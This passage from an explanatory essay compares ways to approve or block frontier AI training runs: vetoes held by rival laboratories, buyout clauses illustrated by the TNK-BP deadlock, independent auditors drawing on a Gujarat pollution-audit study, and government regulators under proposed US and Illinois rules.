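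Some contracts give the chair a casting vote, and the owners take turns appointing the chair. For training runs, that would let the applicant approve its own run whenever its appointee was chair. An independent chair would work better, but an outsider would then make the final decision and the rivals would lose their vetoes.

If nothing else works, one owner can buy out the other. In a "Russian roulette" clause, one owner names a price for half the business, and the other must either buy or sell at that price. An owner that names an unreasonable price may have to pay it. Rival laboratories could use a similar rule, though they don't jointly own a business. The approver would name a sum, and the applicant would either pay it and train, or receive it and give up the run.

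In the first bargaining example, the applicant gained 8 from its run and the approver lost 5. If the approver names 2.5, it loses 2.5 whether or not the applicant trains. The applicant trains, because that leaves it with 5.5 and giving up would leave it with 2.5. If the run were worth only 4 to the applicant, it would take the 2.5 and give up, which is the right outcome because the harm of 5 is greater than the gain. If the approver exaggerated and named 20, the applicant would take the money and give up, and the approver would have paid 20 to avoid a loss of 5.

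Payments between the companies would stop an approver from obstructing a run without paying for it. But the approver would give up half the value of its veto, and the applicant could pay for approval of a run that endangered people outside the bargain. The payments would also create a legal problem, since a company that paid its rival to keep a model off the market would look very much like a member of a cartel.

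Deadlocks between co-owners can be expensive. BP and a group of Russian billionaires each owned half of the oil company TNK-BP. In January 2011, BP agreed to explore the Arctic with Rosneft, the Russian state oil company. The billionaires argued that their contract with BP required it to pursue Russian projects through TNK-BP. A London court froze the Rosneft deal within weeks, and it collapsed in May. Rosneft bought out both owners of TNK-BP in 2013 for about $55 billion in cash and shares.

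The partners' veto worked because BP obeyed the courts, which shows that a contract can stop one company's separate project when the other objects. But both owners had a valuable business to sell when they could no longer work together. Two laboratories that deadlocked over a training run would have no such business to sell, and the one with the better existing model could wait.

### An approver that doesn't compete

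An independent auditor doesn't gain customers by refusing a run, as a rival might, and it can read an application without passing the methods to a competitor. It would be legally safer for each laboratory to give the same auditor a contractual right to stop its runs than to give that right to its rivals.

| | Rival laboratories | Private auditor | Government regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to refuse a safe run | Keeps customers and market position | Fear of blame | Fear of blame, or political pressure |
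| Reason to approve a dangerous run | Wants approval for its own runs in return | Wants to keep the client | Wants its country's companies to win |
| Who sees the plans | Competitors | The auditor's staff | Officials |
| Source of the power to block | A contract that may be illegal | A contract | A law |

Auditors have a different weakness, because the companies they examine often choose and pay them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck part of their work. These auditors were much less likely to falsely report that a factory complied with pollution limits, and the factories reduced their pollution. The laboratories could also pay into a common fund and let someone else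 assign the evaluators. However, judging a training run in advance is harder than remeasuring a factory's emissions.

Rivals could be useful examiners because they understand the technology and have a strong incentive to look for faults that a friendly auditor might miss. A scheme could let them send objections to the auditor without giving them a veto. The auditor would have to answer each objection before deciding. Rivals would see only a summary of the application, so they would catch less than an approver with full access.

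A regulator has the strongest legal position, since companies that obey a binding law aren't conspiring with each other. In the United States, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would license independent organisations to assess AI companies. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A run would go ahead unless the secretary stepped in. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that the bill was still in committee in mid-September and that its sponsor hoped for a hearing in November. Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028.
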